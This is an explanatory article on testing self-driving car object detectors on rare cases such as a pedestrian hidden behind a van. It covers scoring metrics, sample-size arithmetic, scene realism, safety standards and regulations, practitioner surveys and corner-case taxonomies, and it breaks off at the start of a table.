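# Testing self-driving object detectors on rare cases, and how realistic the test scenes should be

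## What object detectors do and why rare cases need their own tests

An object detector is the part of a self-driving car's software that takes data from a camera or a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) and returns a labelled box for each object it finds. Engineers test a detector by comparing its boxes with the correct ones, which make up the ground truth, and counting the misses, which are objects the detector fails to report. Most test scenes come from recordings of ordinary driving. These recordings rarely include an overturned truck or a horse on the road, so a detector can miss such objects every time and still score well. Engineers therefore also run stress tests, which contain far more rare or difficult scenes than ordinary driving does. They pick these scenes out of large recordings, alter existing scenes or build new ones. Researchers disagree about how closely such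 scenes should follow the arrangements of real traffic.

A pedestrian at night is about to step into the road from behind a parked van that hides half of her body. If 1 in every 10,000 encounters between a car and a pedestrian is like this, and a car in a city has 100 pedestrian encounters an hour, it will meet this case about once in 100 hours of driving. These numbers, and all later frequencies for this example, are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

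### From sensor data to boxes

A detector receives a camera image as a grid of pixel colours. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detectors for autonomous vehicles, describes the usual sequence. A neural network first turns the pixels into features, which are numerical summaries of edges, textures and larger shapes. The detector then proposes regions that may contain an object, assigns each region a class and adjusts the box around it. Each box has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. When several boxes cover the same object, a clean-up step typically keeps the one with the highest score.

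LiDAR data is a three-dimensional cloud of points. Some detectors project the points onto a grid viewed from above, which is fast but loses detail about height. Others process the points directly, which takes more computation, or arrange them as an image in which each pixel holds a distance. The output is a set of three-dimensional boxes, again with classes and confidence scores.

Cameras and LiDAR fail in different conditions. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. It notes that cameras capture edges, colour and lighting well but make it hard to place an object in three dimensions. LiDAR places objects accurately, but its points are sparse and its range typically ends at 50 to 150 metres. Many systems fuse the two. For the pedestrian behind the van, fusion should help with the darkness,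 because LiDAR supplies its own light, but much less with the van, which blocks both sensors from nearly the same angle.

In a modular driving system, the detector runs first. A tracker then links its boxes over time, a prediction module estimates where each tracked object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. The nuScenes benchmark lets a detector use only the last half-second of sensor data but lets a tracker use everything since the scene began, so a tracker can carry an object through a short gap in detections. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that an error in a single frame may matter little, while the same error over a run of frames can be dangerous. If the detector doesn't report the pedestrian behind the van until she has stepped out, the tracker has no track to carry forward, and the planner has no reason to slow down.

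### Scoring a detector

To score a predicted box, an evaluator must decide whether it matches a real object. The traditional measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. *ViCo3D* (2026), a paper on LiDAR detection, states the common rule that a predicted box is a true positive if its class is correct and its IoU with a ground-truth box exceeds a threshold, and that a ground-truth object without a match is a false negative, or miss. A predicted box that matches no object is a false positive.

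The threshold matters a good deal for small objects. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that KITTI, an older benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe, uses a threshold of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose a predicted box is the right size but sits 30 centimetres too far forward. For a car 4.5 metres long, the overlap is 4.2 metres out of a combined 4.8, an IoU of 0.875, and the car counts as found. For a pedestrian with a footprint 60 centimetres square, the same error lowers the IoU to one third. That counts as a miss and a false positive, although a planner would have braked for the box.

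For this reason Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU and matched boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, averaging the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still follows this protocol, which scores pedestrians only within 40 metres of the car. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in just under three seconds. The 4-metre limit is a weakness in crowded places, because a box on the far side of the van could count as finding the pedestrian.

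After matching, two ratios describe the result. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of misses. Suppose a test contains five pedestrians and the detector returns six boxes. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident, with both ratios recalculated after each box.

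| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision (AP) condenses such a table into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. By the usual convention, the precision at each recall level is the highest that the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. In this example, the precision is 1 for the first two pedestrians, 0.75 for the third, 0.67 for the fourth and 0 for the fifth, whom the detector never detects. AP is the mean of these five values, about 0.68. Benchmarks then average AP over object classes to get mean average precision (mAP).

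The makers of a self-driving car choose a confidence threshold, and the software ignores boxes below it. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector in the table finds three pedestrians and raises one false alarm. At 0.3, it finds four and raises two. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports counts at a fixed threshold of 0.3 beside the mAP, to describe the detector at one setting of the kind that matters in deployment. The paper treats recall as more critical than precision at that setting, because missing a pedestrian or cyclist is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. For tests on rare cases, counts at a fixed threshold are more useful than AP, which also reflects thresholds the car will never use.

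Neither kind of score shows which pedestrian the detector missed. If the fifth person in the table is the one behind the van, the detector misses her at every threshold. That miss is noticeable in a test of five people, but not in a test that mirrors ordinary driving. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in that position half of the time. With the invented frequencies, that is one miss in every 200 hours of driving, which is alarming for a fleet of any size, yet it would lower overall pedestrian recall by only 0.005 percentage points.

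Published results show the same effect on a larger scale. In the 2019 comparison by Caesar and colleagues, the LiDAR detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 30.5 and 30.4 per cent. For bicycles alone, PointPillars scored 1.1 per cent and MonoDIS 24.5. Both detectors are long out of date, but an average can still hide a gap like this. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap within a single class. It describes a comparison at the self-driving company Waymo between a vehicle detector trained entirely on human labels and one trained largely on automatic labels. The two were about equal on common vehicles. On rare ones, such as unusually large vehicles, the detector trained on human labels had an AP of 60.18 and the other 43.59.

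### Rare, hard and never seen in training

A case is rare if it seldom occurs within the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day its makers intend it for. A case is hard if detectors tend to fail on it, so a case that is hard for one generation of detectors may be easy for the next. A rare or hard case may or may not have been in the training data, depending on the detector.

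These properties often go together, so they are easy to confuse. A distant pedestrian mostly hidden by a row of parked cars is hard to detect but common on city streets. An ambulance straight ahead in clear daylight is uncommon but probably easy to detect. It may well be in the training data too, since nuScenes includes hand-picked scenes with ambulances and animals. Rain is common in most places where people drive, but a detector trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather, has had no examples of it.

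Papers use "rare" and "hard" differently, which matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues call an object "rare" if the training data holds too few examples like it, and "hard" if the sensor data is inherently ambiguous, as when something blocks most of the view. More data should solve the problem of rare objects but not that of hard ones. To filter out hard objects, they set aside anything with 200 LiDAR points or fewer, or at a distance of 50 metres or more. *CenterNet3D* (2020) explains that "hard" in KITTI is an official difficulty level based on an object's size, how much of it is hidden and whether the image cuts it off. The level does not depend on how often the case arises on the road.

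In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case only in relation to the training set, as a scene whose probability under the training data is close to zero. A scene stops being a corner case once the training data includes enough scenes like it. They object to defining corner cases by example because one earlier taxonomy lists traffic jams as an anomaly, even though the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell at the time of writing operate only in traffic jams.

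Each scheme classifies the pedestrian behind the van differently. We assume she is rare on the road, and she is likely to be hard to detect. Jiang and colleagues' filter would probably set her aside as ambiguous, because half a person at night and at some distance returns few LiDAR points. Schmidt and colleagues treat a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car as risky but known, and as a problem of driving behaviour (slowing down beside parked vehicles) more than of perception. Both views are partly right when the van hides her completely, but they fit less well when half of her is visible, because that half provides a good deal of evidence that a driver would expect the detector to use.

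### Realism, ecological validity and coverage

Anyone who builds a test scene has to decide in what ways it should resemble real traffic. A scene's layout is which objects are in it, where they stand and which way they face. Layout realism is how closely the layouts of test scenes match those of real traffic. For example, a van parked along the kerb with a pedestrian at its front bumper is an ordinary layout, while a van standing sideways across a zebra crossing with six pedestrians behind it is possible but very unusual.

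Sensor realism is how closely simulated images or LiDAR points match what a real sensor would record of the same scene, however the scene is arranged. An image can look convincing without being a close match, although people sometimes judge sensor realism by appearance. A rendered night scene, for example, may look superb but lack the noise and motion blur of the car's camera, and a detector may react to differences that nobody notices by eye. A LiDAR scan hardly has an appearance in this sense, and its realism depends on the number of points on the pedestrian, their pattern and the strength of the reflections.

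Layout realism and sensor realism vary independently. An engineer can copy the layout of a recorded street exactly but render it with crude graphics. If a detector fails on that scene, the graphics may be the cause. An engineer can also cut a pedestrian out of a real photograph and paste her onto the roof of a van, with matching light and grain. A failure there may show a real weakness in the detector, but in a situation that no car will meet.

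Both kinds of realism matter because they support ecological validity, the degree to which a test result holds for driving on real roads in the ODD, but they do not guarantee it. Ten thousand flawless scenes from sunny afternoons are little help in predicting how a system will drive at night. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a test of a whole driving system can lose its validity. In a false rejection, the car fails because the test puts it in a situation it could not possibly handle, for instance when another vehicle cuts in too late for any brakes. In a false acceptance, the pass mark is so loose that the car may pass by luck. Detector tests have close equivalents. A simulator's ground truth includes a pedestrian entirely hidden behind the van, but no sensor can see her, so failing to detect her should not count as a miss.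 A 4-metre matching limit beside a van is too loose, because a detection almost 4 metres away from a pedestrian could still count as finding her.

Coverage is the share of the relevant conditions and combinations of conditions that a test includes. If the engineers distinguish five degrees of concealment, four distances, three levels of street lighting and three kinds of clothing, the van example alone has 180 combinations, and a test that includes 45 of them has 25 per cent coverage. This percentage doesn't measure whether the engineers listed the right conditions. Recorded traffic has high ecological validity almost by definition, but Li and colleagues observe that driving on public roads covers rare incidents poorly. A simulator can produce all 180 combinations in an afternoon, including some that may never occur in real traffic.

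### How much ordinary driving a rare case needs

One might still hope to avoid built scenes by driving for long enough. The hope fails on simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian behind the van in any one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

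(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 encounters with no misses. The safety case and the standards behind it determine how low the bound must be, but 1 in 10,000 is not excessive when each miss may injure somebody.

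In natural driving, the case occurs in only 1 of 10,000 pedestrian encounters, so collecting 30,000 examples takes 300 million encounters. At 100 encounters an hour, that is 3 million hours of driving, or more than three years for 100 cars running nonstop. This covers only one kind of case and assumes the detector misses none of the examples. A single miss raises the number needed for the same confidence to about 47,000. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would have roughly a one in four chance of missing at least once in 30,000 examples.

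Independent encounters are also harder to collect than they seem. The validation part of nuScenes contains about 122,000 objects within scoring range, but they come from only 150 scenes with about 40 labelled moments each, so one parked car or waiting pedestrian may appear 40 times. Forty images of the same woman behind the same van are much closer to one independent encounter than to forty. Changing the detector raises a similar difficulty, because the clean record came from the old version.

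The best-known estimate of this kind uses the same formula. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Setting p to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

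Kalra and Paddock compared fleets with mileage in 2016, when Google's 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but it would have to cover the same total mileage. That mileage depends heavily on the event being measured. For injuries and for crashes of all kinds, which are far more common than deaths, they found that a few million failure-free miles could be enough. Road testing can therefore be useful for more common events, but it becomes impractical for very rare ones, and the case of the pedestrian behind the van is far too rare for it.

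Liu and Feng named the wider problem the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are so rare, among so many possible combinations of road, weather and behaviour, that most available data contains very little information about them. The problem gets worse as systems become safer, because they produce fewer of the events their developers could learn from. An earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), contrasts it with the older "curse of dimensionality". In that older problem, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the 180 combinations above would grow with every further condition. With the curse of rarity, the amount needed grows as the event becomes rarer, even if the engineers know exactly which event they want.

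Rare cases make training harder as well as testing. A neural network learns in small steps, each guided by a gradient that the training software estimates from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng compare an estimate from all the scenes in a batch with one that counts only the safety-critical scenes. Under their assumptions, both are right on average, but the first has at least 1/p times the variance of the second, where p is the probability of a critical scene. If 1 in 10,000 scenes is critical, that factor is 10,000. They add that imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one, while existing remedies usually handle less than a thousand to one.

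The factor of 10,000 is best treated as an illustration, because the theorem assumes that ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the gradient on average. This seems too pessimistic for a detector, since a network presumably learns something about half-hidden pedestrians from thousands of pedestrians in full view. Liu and Feng say that the condition keeps the theory simple and need not hold strictly. Their claim about testing doesn't depend on it, because that claim uses the same counting argument as the 3/n bound.

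With a stress test, engineers do not have to wait for 300 million encounters if they can stage or simulate the pedestrian behind the van 30,000 times, with real variety among the scenes. The resulting bound on the failure rate holds for the test scenes, and it applies to the road only to the extent that those scenes resemble real encounters. Even then, engineers have to reweight the result by how often each kind of scene occurs to get a failure rate for real driving.

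## Deciding what a test has to show

Engineers run stress tests for four purposes: to show that a failure can happen, to find its cause, to estimate how often it will happen on the road, and to check that a new software version performs no worse than the last one. The purpose largely determines how closely the scene layouts must match real traffic.

### Finding failures and their causes

One fair scene in which the detector misses something is enough to show that a failure can happen. Suppose a developer claims that the detector finds every pedestrian within 40 metres who is at least half visible to the sensors. If it misses one such pedestrian beside a van standing sideways across a zebra crossing, the claim is false, even if no car in the fleet meets that arrangement in ten years. The layout must be physically possible and within the operational design domain (ODD), but it doesn't have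 to be common. Realistic sensor data matters more than how common the layout is, because crude graphics alone could cause the miss.

A test that searches for scenes where the detector misses an object provides very little evidence of how good the detector is. Engineers who try enough scenes will probably find a miss in any detector, and if they find none, they may only have looked in the wrong places.

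To find the cause, the engineers have to change one condition and hold the others fixed. This is hard to do with recorded traffic, because conditions often occur together. A pedestrian half hidden by a van is usually also at the kerb, in the van's shadow and close to a large vehicle. Suppose the engineers build 100 scenes for each of four combinations of conditions and count the misses (the numbers are invented).

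| | In full view | Half hidden by the van |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 | 42 |
| Night | 8 | 50 |

Hiding half of the pedestrian adds about 40 misses both by day and at night, while darkness adds 6 to 8. If the recordings contained only fully visible pedestrians by day and half-hidden ones at night, the engineers would see 2 misses by day and 50 at night, and could not tell which condition caused the increase.

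The engineers may still wonder whether the detector misses the pedestrian because of the van or only because half the body is hidden. They can replace the van with a plain grey board of the same outline. If the misses continue, the van itself is not the cause. No street has such boards, but here an unrealistic layout is more informative than a realistic one. A cause found in an artificial scene may have less effect on a busy street, so the engineers should then go back to realistic scenes, uncover the pedestrian and check that the misses fall.

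### Estimating rates and comparing versions

Estimating how often the detector will fail on the road needs the most layout realism. If the engineers divide encounters into kinds, the miss rate on the road is

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … ,

where w is the share of real encounters that belong to each kind and m is the detector's miss rate on that kind. Suppose that in 90 per cent of real encounters with a pedestrian behind a van, the van stands parallel to the kerb, and in 10 per cent it stands at an angle. The detector misses 45 per cent of the pedestrians behind parallel vans and 95 per cent of those behind angled ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a miss rate of 70 per cent. With the road's proportions, the rate is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 50 per cent. At one such encounter in 100 hours, that is one miss in 200 hours of driving instead of one in 143.

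The test therefore doesn't need angled vans in their real proportion, as long as the engineers know that proportion from recorded traffic. But reweighting cannot supply a miss rate for a kind of scene that the test left out. It also cannot correct for test scenes that differ from real ones of the same kind, for instance if every angled van in the test stands at 90 degrees and most real ones stand at 10. Layouts that never occur in real traffic get a weight of zero, so they don't affect the estimate.

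Checking a new version needs much less realism, because the engineers compare two detectors on the same scenes. Suppose that out of 1,000 scenes, the new version misses a pedestrian in 40 where the old one found her, and finds her in 20 where the old one missed her. The two versions do equally well on the other 940, so those scenes don't help to compare them. If both versions were equally good, at least 40 of the 60 disagreements would go against the new one in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests, so the new version is probably worse on these scenes. The most important requirement is that both versions get the same scenes and sensor data.

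Realism matters again if the new version detects objects better behind parallel vans but worse behind angled ones, because whether that is an improvement depends on how often each arrangement occurs on real roads. A fixed set of scenes also becomes less useful as developers fix the failures it exposes, because the detector is gradually fitted to those particular scenes.

### What the safety standards require

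Several voluntary standards cover this work. They mostly use the word "scenario", which means a sequence of traffic situations rather than a single frame.

The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian behind a van even when the camera, computer and software all work as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults.

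ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A pedestrian crossing in full view is usually known and not hazardous. The pedestrian behind the van is known and hazardous once the engineers have found that the detector misses people there. An unknown hazardous scenario might be one that nobody has thought of yet, such as the detector missing a real person next to a van with a life-size photograph of a crowd on its side. Other unknown scenarios are not hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, for instance by improving the detector or narrowing the ODD, and show that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptably low.

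This work serves more than one of the purposes above. Strange layouts help developers discover unknown hazards and find what triggers them, but they don't measure the hazards that remain unknown. For that, developers need a sample that roughly matches the real proportions of conditions in the ODD, and the 3/n arithmetic applies again. ISO 21448 gives no general figure for sufficient coverage because it leaves developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

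ISO 34502, also from 2022, sets a stronger requirement for layout realism. It describes how to evaluate an automated driving system on "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios. Developers can use traffic data to decide which speeds, distances and manoeuvres count as foreseeable, and coverage is then measured against that range. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, but the principle extends easily enough to city streets. There, a pedestrian behind a van parked along the kerb is clearly foreseeable, while six people behind a van standing sideways across a zebra crossing is an arguable case. If engineers judge foreseeability by frequency alone, they may exclude the cases a stress test is for, since a large fleet will eventually meet arrangements that no single driver would expect.

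UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires developers to make a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance, but developers must argue that their testing adequately covers the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in, and that any simulation they rely on gives valid results. They may use unrealistic layouts if they can justify the conclusions they draw from them.

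ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies most directly to a detector because it covers AI components in road vehicles. It extends safety work to training and test data, including whether a dataset is representative and complete. These aims can conflict in a test set of limited size. Pedestrians behind vans at night are so rare in city traffic that a representative set may contain too few of them to be complete. Developers can keep a separate set for each aim, or one set with known weights that restore the frequencies found in traffic.

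### Rules from the UN, the EU and the United States

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, a 1958 agreement and a 1998 agreement, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicles without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it and voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

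The rules under the 1958 agreement are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

According to a news agency summary, WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must validate their systems through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet "strict credibility criteria". A developer who renders 30,000 scenes with the pedestrian behind the van will therefore need evidence, beyond their number, that the renderings are good enough for the purpose. The draft rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance metric, according to the law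 firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The draft global regulation's general standard is that the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's summary, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, objected that this standard lacks objective measurement criteria, because the draft defines neither the human baseline nor a way to demonstrate equivalence. It asked for performance metrics based on scenarios.

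The objection is strong, because comparing a system with human drivers partly means comparing rates, which requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. Scenario-based metrics would be easier to measure, but passing a list of scenarios would not establish a rate unless someone also weighted each scenario by how often it occurs. The UN is still working on this. According to the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a follow-up group's first session, set for 7 to 11 December 2026, includes both SOTIF and "competent and careful driver assessments".

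The European Union has had binding rules since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the procedure by which an authority approves a type of vehicle, for automated driving in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in valet parking. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The 2022 text defines three groups of scenarios:

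- Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical situations within the ODD.
- Critical scenarios involve edge cases, such as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, or weaknesses of the system under conditions such as heavy rain or low sun.
- Failure scenarios involve broken components.

The manufacturer must document how it selected scenarios from all three groups. A nominal scenario has a realistic layout by definition, while a critical scenario can have a very unusual one. The pedestrian behind the van could be nominal if the car has ample time to slow down and critical if the detector reports her late. The case also falls under the regulation's definition of operational safety, which gives missed detection as an example of a hazard without a fault.

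Two further provisions affect test design. The regulation includes criteria for assessing the manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". It also defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Neither a single failure in a strange layout nor passing every test on a list of critical scenarios can show how the overall risk compares.

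In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. In January, NHTSA requested comments on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), asking whether the test procedures are feasible and improve safety, and whether they conflict with existing American standards. NHTSA expects each country in the 1998 agreement to begin incorporating all or part of the UN text into national rules, or to notify the forum if it cannot.

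According to an opinion piece in Streetsblog, NHTSA said in July that it was speeding up the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The piece argues that the standards should cover rare cases, such as a police officer waving traffic through against the signal, and that manufacturers should demonstrate what the car does when its confidence drops. These are the writer's proposals, not commitments by NHTSA.

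### What practitioners report

The people who run these tests have not settled how much realism or coverage is enough. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered testing complete driving systems, from simulation to public roads.

An engineering manager in Belgium said that critical scenarios made by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. A chief engineer at a Chinese carmaker said the realism of images and point clouds is hard to judge. Participants described ways to add scenarios, such as combining road recordings with generated scenes, but nobody reported an established method for deciding when coverage or realism is sufficient. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear,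 and two said time and resources limit how much they test.

The participants did agree that the fidelity a simulation needs depends on its use. A simulator adequate for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. This fits the distinction between purposes above, although the interviews were more about simulators than layouts.

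Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts, and none was based in the United States. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not observe any testing or inspect test records. They asked broad questions about acceptance criteria and main challenges, so a company might have a method for judging realism that its employee didn't mention. The doubts are credible as the experience of these nine people, but they do not show how common such doubts are in the industry.

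A larger survey found more concern about variety than about realism. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed questionnaires from 100 people who test automated driving systems, 59 per cent of them from research and 41 per cent from industry. They then asked some of the respondents open-ended questions, for example about the shortcomings of their current methods. Of the follow-up responses, 58.9 per cent mentioned a lack of diverse corner cases, and 50.7 per cent mentioned the gap between simulation and real conditions.

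The 58.9 per cent is a share of these responses, not of the 100 respondents. Liao and colleagues report 27 participants in the follow-up but do not give the number of responses behind the percentage. It fits 43 out of 73, which would mean that some people answered several questions. The follow-up also favoured people with strong opinions, because the researchers chose willing respondents who had given low or high ratings. They also asked about shortcomings, which encourages complaints. Engineers on confidential projects are probably underrepresented in the main sample, because the researchers found respondents through personal contacts and by sending 5,200 emails to addresses on the code-sharing site GitHub.

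The complaint about corner cases came mainly from people who test perception or end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Yet 79 per cent of the ratings for perception testing were positive, the highest share for any module. Many testers therefore seem to find their methods broadly adequate but still want more varied scenes. One respondent wanted a scene that combined several familiar conditions, with a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night.

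More varied scenes can be less realistic. Among responses about scenarios generated by large language models, 76 per cent described the results as inaccurate, and most of these came from researchers. The problems included cars that accelerate instantly from 0 to 100 miles an hour and traffic lights that change unpredictably. Software can reject an impossible acceleration, but judging whether a pedestrian would plausibly stand where the generator put her takes some knowledge of how people behave around parked vehicles.

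## Listing the rare cases to test

Engineers who want more varied scenes first need a list of what to vary. They can take it from a taxonomy of difficult cases, from a hazard analysis that works through the sensing process step by step, or from records of failures on the road. Each source misses cases that another would supply.

### Taxonomies of corner cases

Many researchers call the cases on such a list "corner cases". An early definition, which Schmidt and colleagues quote, requires a relevant object that nobody could predict in a relevant location. That is hard to turn into a list, because it gives no hint of where to look. In *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2020), Breitenstein and colleagues sorted corner cases for cameras into five levels, roughly in order of how hard it is for software to recognise them as abnormal:

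- At the pixel level, the image itself has faults, such as a dead pixel or a large overexposed area.
- At the domain level, the whole scene looks different although it contains the usual objects, as in fog or an unfamiliar country.
- At the object level, something appears that the detector has not met before, such as an unfamiliar animal.
- At the scene level, familiar objects appear in an unusual place or in unusual numbers.
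- At the scenario level, the difficulty lies in how a situation develops over several images.

Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to LiDAR and radar in 2021. A team can use the levels as a checklist to notice, for example, that it has collected forty strange objects but no overexposed images.

Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases by their low probability under the training data and distinguish two types instead of five. Let P(x) be the probability of an image under the training data and P(y) that of its label. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows something new (P(x) > 0, P(y) ≈ 0). In a co-variate corner case, the whole image looks unfamiliar but its objects belong to known classes (P(x) ≈ 0, P(y) > 0).

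The table classifies five scenes under both schemes, for a detector whose training data contains no scenes like them except the last.

| Scene | Level | Type by training data |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun overexposes half of the camera image | Pixel | Co-variate |
| Heavy rain falls on an ordinary street | Domain | Co-variate |
| A horse stands in the lane | Object | Semantic |
| A van stands sideways across a zebra crossing | Scene | Semantic, or not a corner case at all |
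| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | Scenario | Neither |

The schemes agree fairly well on the first three scenes, but only for this detector. If developers add enough rainy streets and horses to the training data, both scenes stop being corner cases under the newer definition, but their levels stay the same. Developers can therefore use a list based on levels for several detectors, but they need to revise a list based on training data each time they retrain.

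How to classify the van on the crossing depends on how the detector works. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a familiar object in an odd place acts like an unknown object if the model relies on location, and causes no difficulty if the model ignores it. Engineers rarely know in advance whether a large neural network relies on location. They would have to test it, for instance by moving the same van from the kerb to the crossing and comparing the results. The classification therefore cannot help them much in choosing the test, because they need the test's results to classify the case.

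The disagreement about the pedestrian is more serious. In the older taxonomy she is a "risky scenario", a situation that occurs in the training data but can still end in a collision. Schmidt and colleagues put her outside both of their types because they regard her mainly as a problem of driving behaviour. A team that based its list only on their definition would leave her out, even if its detector missed half of such pedestrians while they were partly visible.

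An overturned truck is also hard to classify. Schmidt and colleagues explain that semantic cases include unfamiliar forms of known categories, which fits an overturned truck. But its label is still "truck", which is common in any training set, so P(y) is not close to zero and the truck fails the formal test for a semantic case. It isn't a co-variate case either, because the rest of the image looks normal. It can still meet the general definition, since the combination of this image and this label is new. Their explanation is probably a better guide here than the formal test, and engineers should list unusual forms of known classes separately from new classes.

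Almost every image is new when compared pixel by pixel, so the probability P(x) has to be approximated. For changes that affect a whole image, Schmidt and colleagues propose estimating how densely the training images surround it in the network's internal features, for example from the distances to its nearest neighbours. For new objects, they use a network that outputs an uncertainty estimate for each pixel. Both methods need an image to work on, so they can flag strange scenes in recorded data but can't suggest scenes that nobody has recorded or imagined.

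The levels have the opposite weakness, because people supply the examples. Schmidt and colleagues observe that people draw them from situations that humans find difficult, which may not be the ones that a neural network finds difficult. Assigning a scene to one level can also hide a combination. For a detector trained by day, the pedestrian behind the van at night combines darkness, which belongs to the domain level, with stepping out, which belongs to the scenario level. Schmidt and colleagues tested one such combination by adding artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small objects lying on roads. Neither scheme ranks cases by how often they occur or how severe the outcome could be.

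### Working through the sensing process with CV-HAZOP

Engineers doing a hazard analysis start from how the system works and look for what could go wrong at each step. Chemical engineers developed one method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in the 1960s and 1970s. They take one property of one part of a plant, such as the flow in a pipe, and combine it with each guide word from a fixed set. For flow, "none" could mean a blocked pipe, "more" a stuck valve, and "reverse" a backflow. The guide words help them consider deviations they might otherwise miss.

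Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to cameras and image-processing software in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They divided the path from the light to the result into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. For each part they listed properties, combined them with the guide words and recorded what each combination could mean and what harm it could do. The checklist has more than 900 entries and covers computer vision in general, so a team testing a car must pick out the entries that apply.

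The next table covers the seven parts for the pedestrian behind the van. The entries are made up for this example and do not come from the published checklist.

| Part of the path | Guide word and property | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
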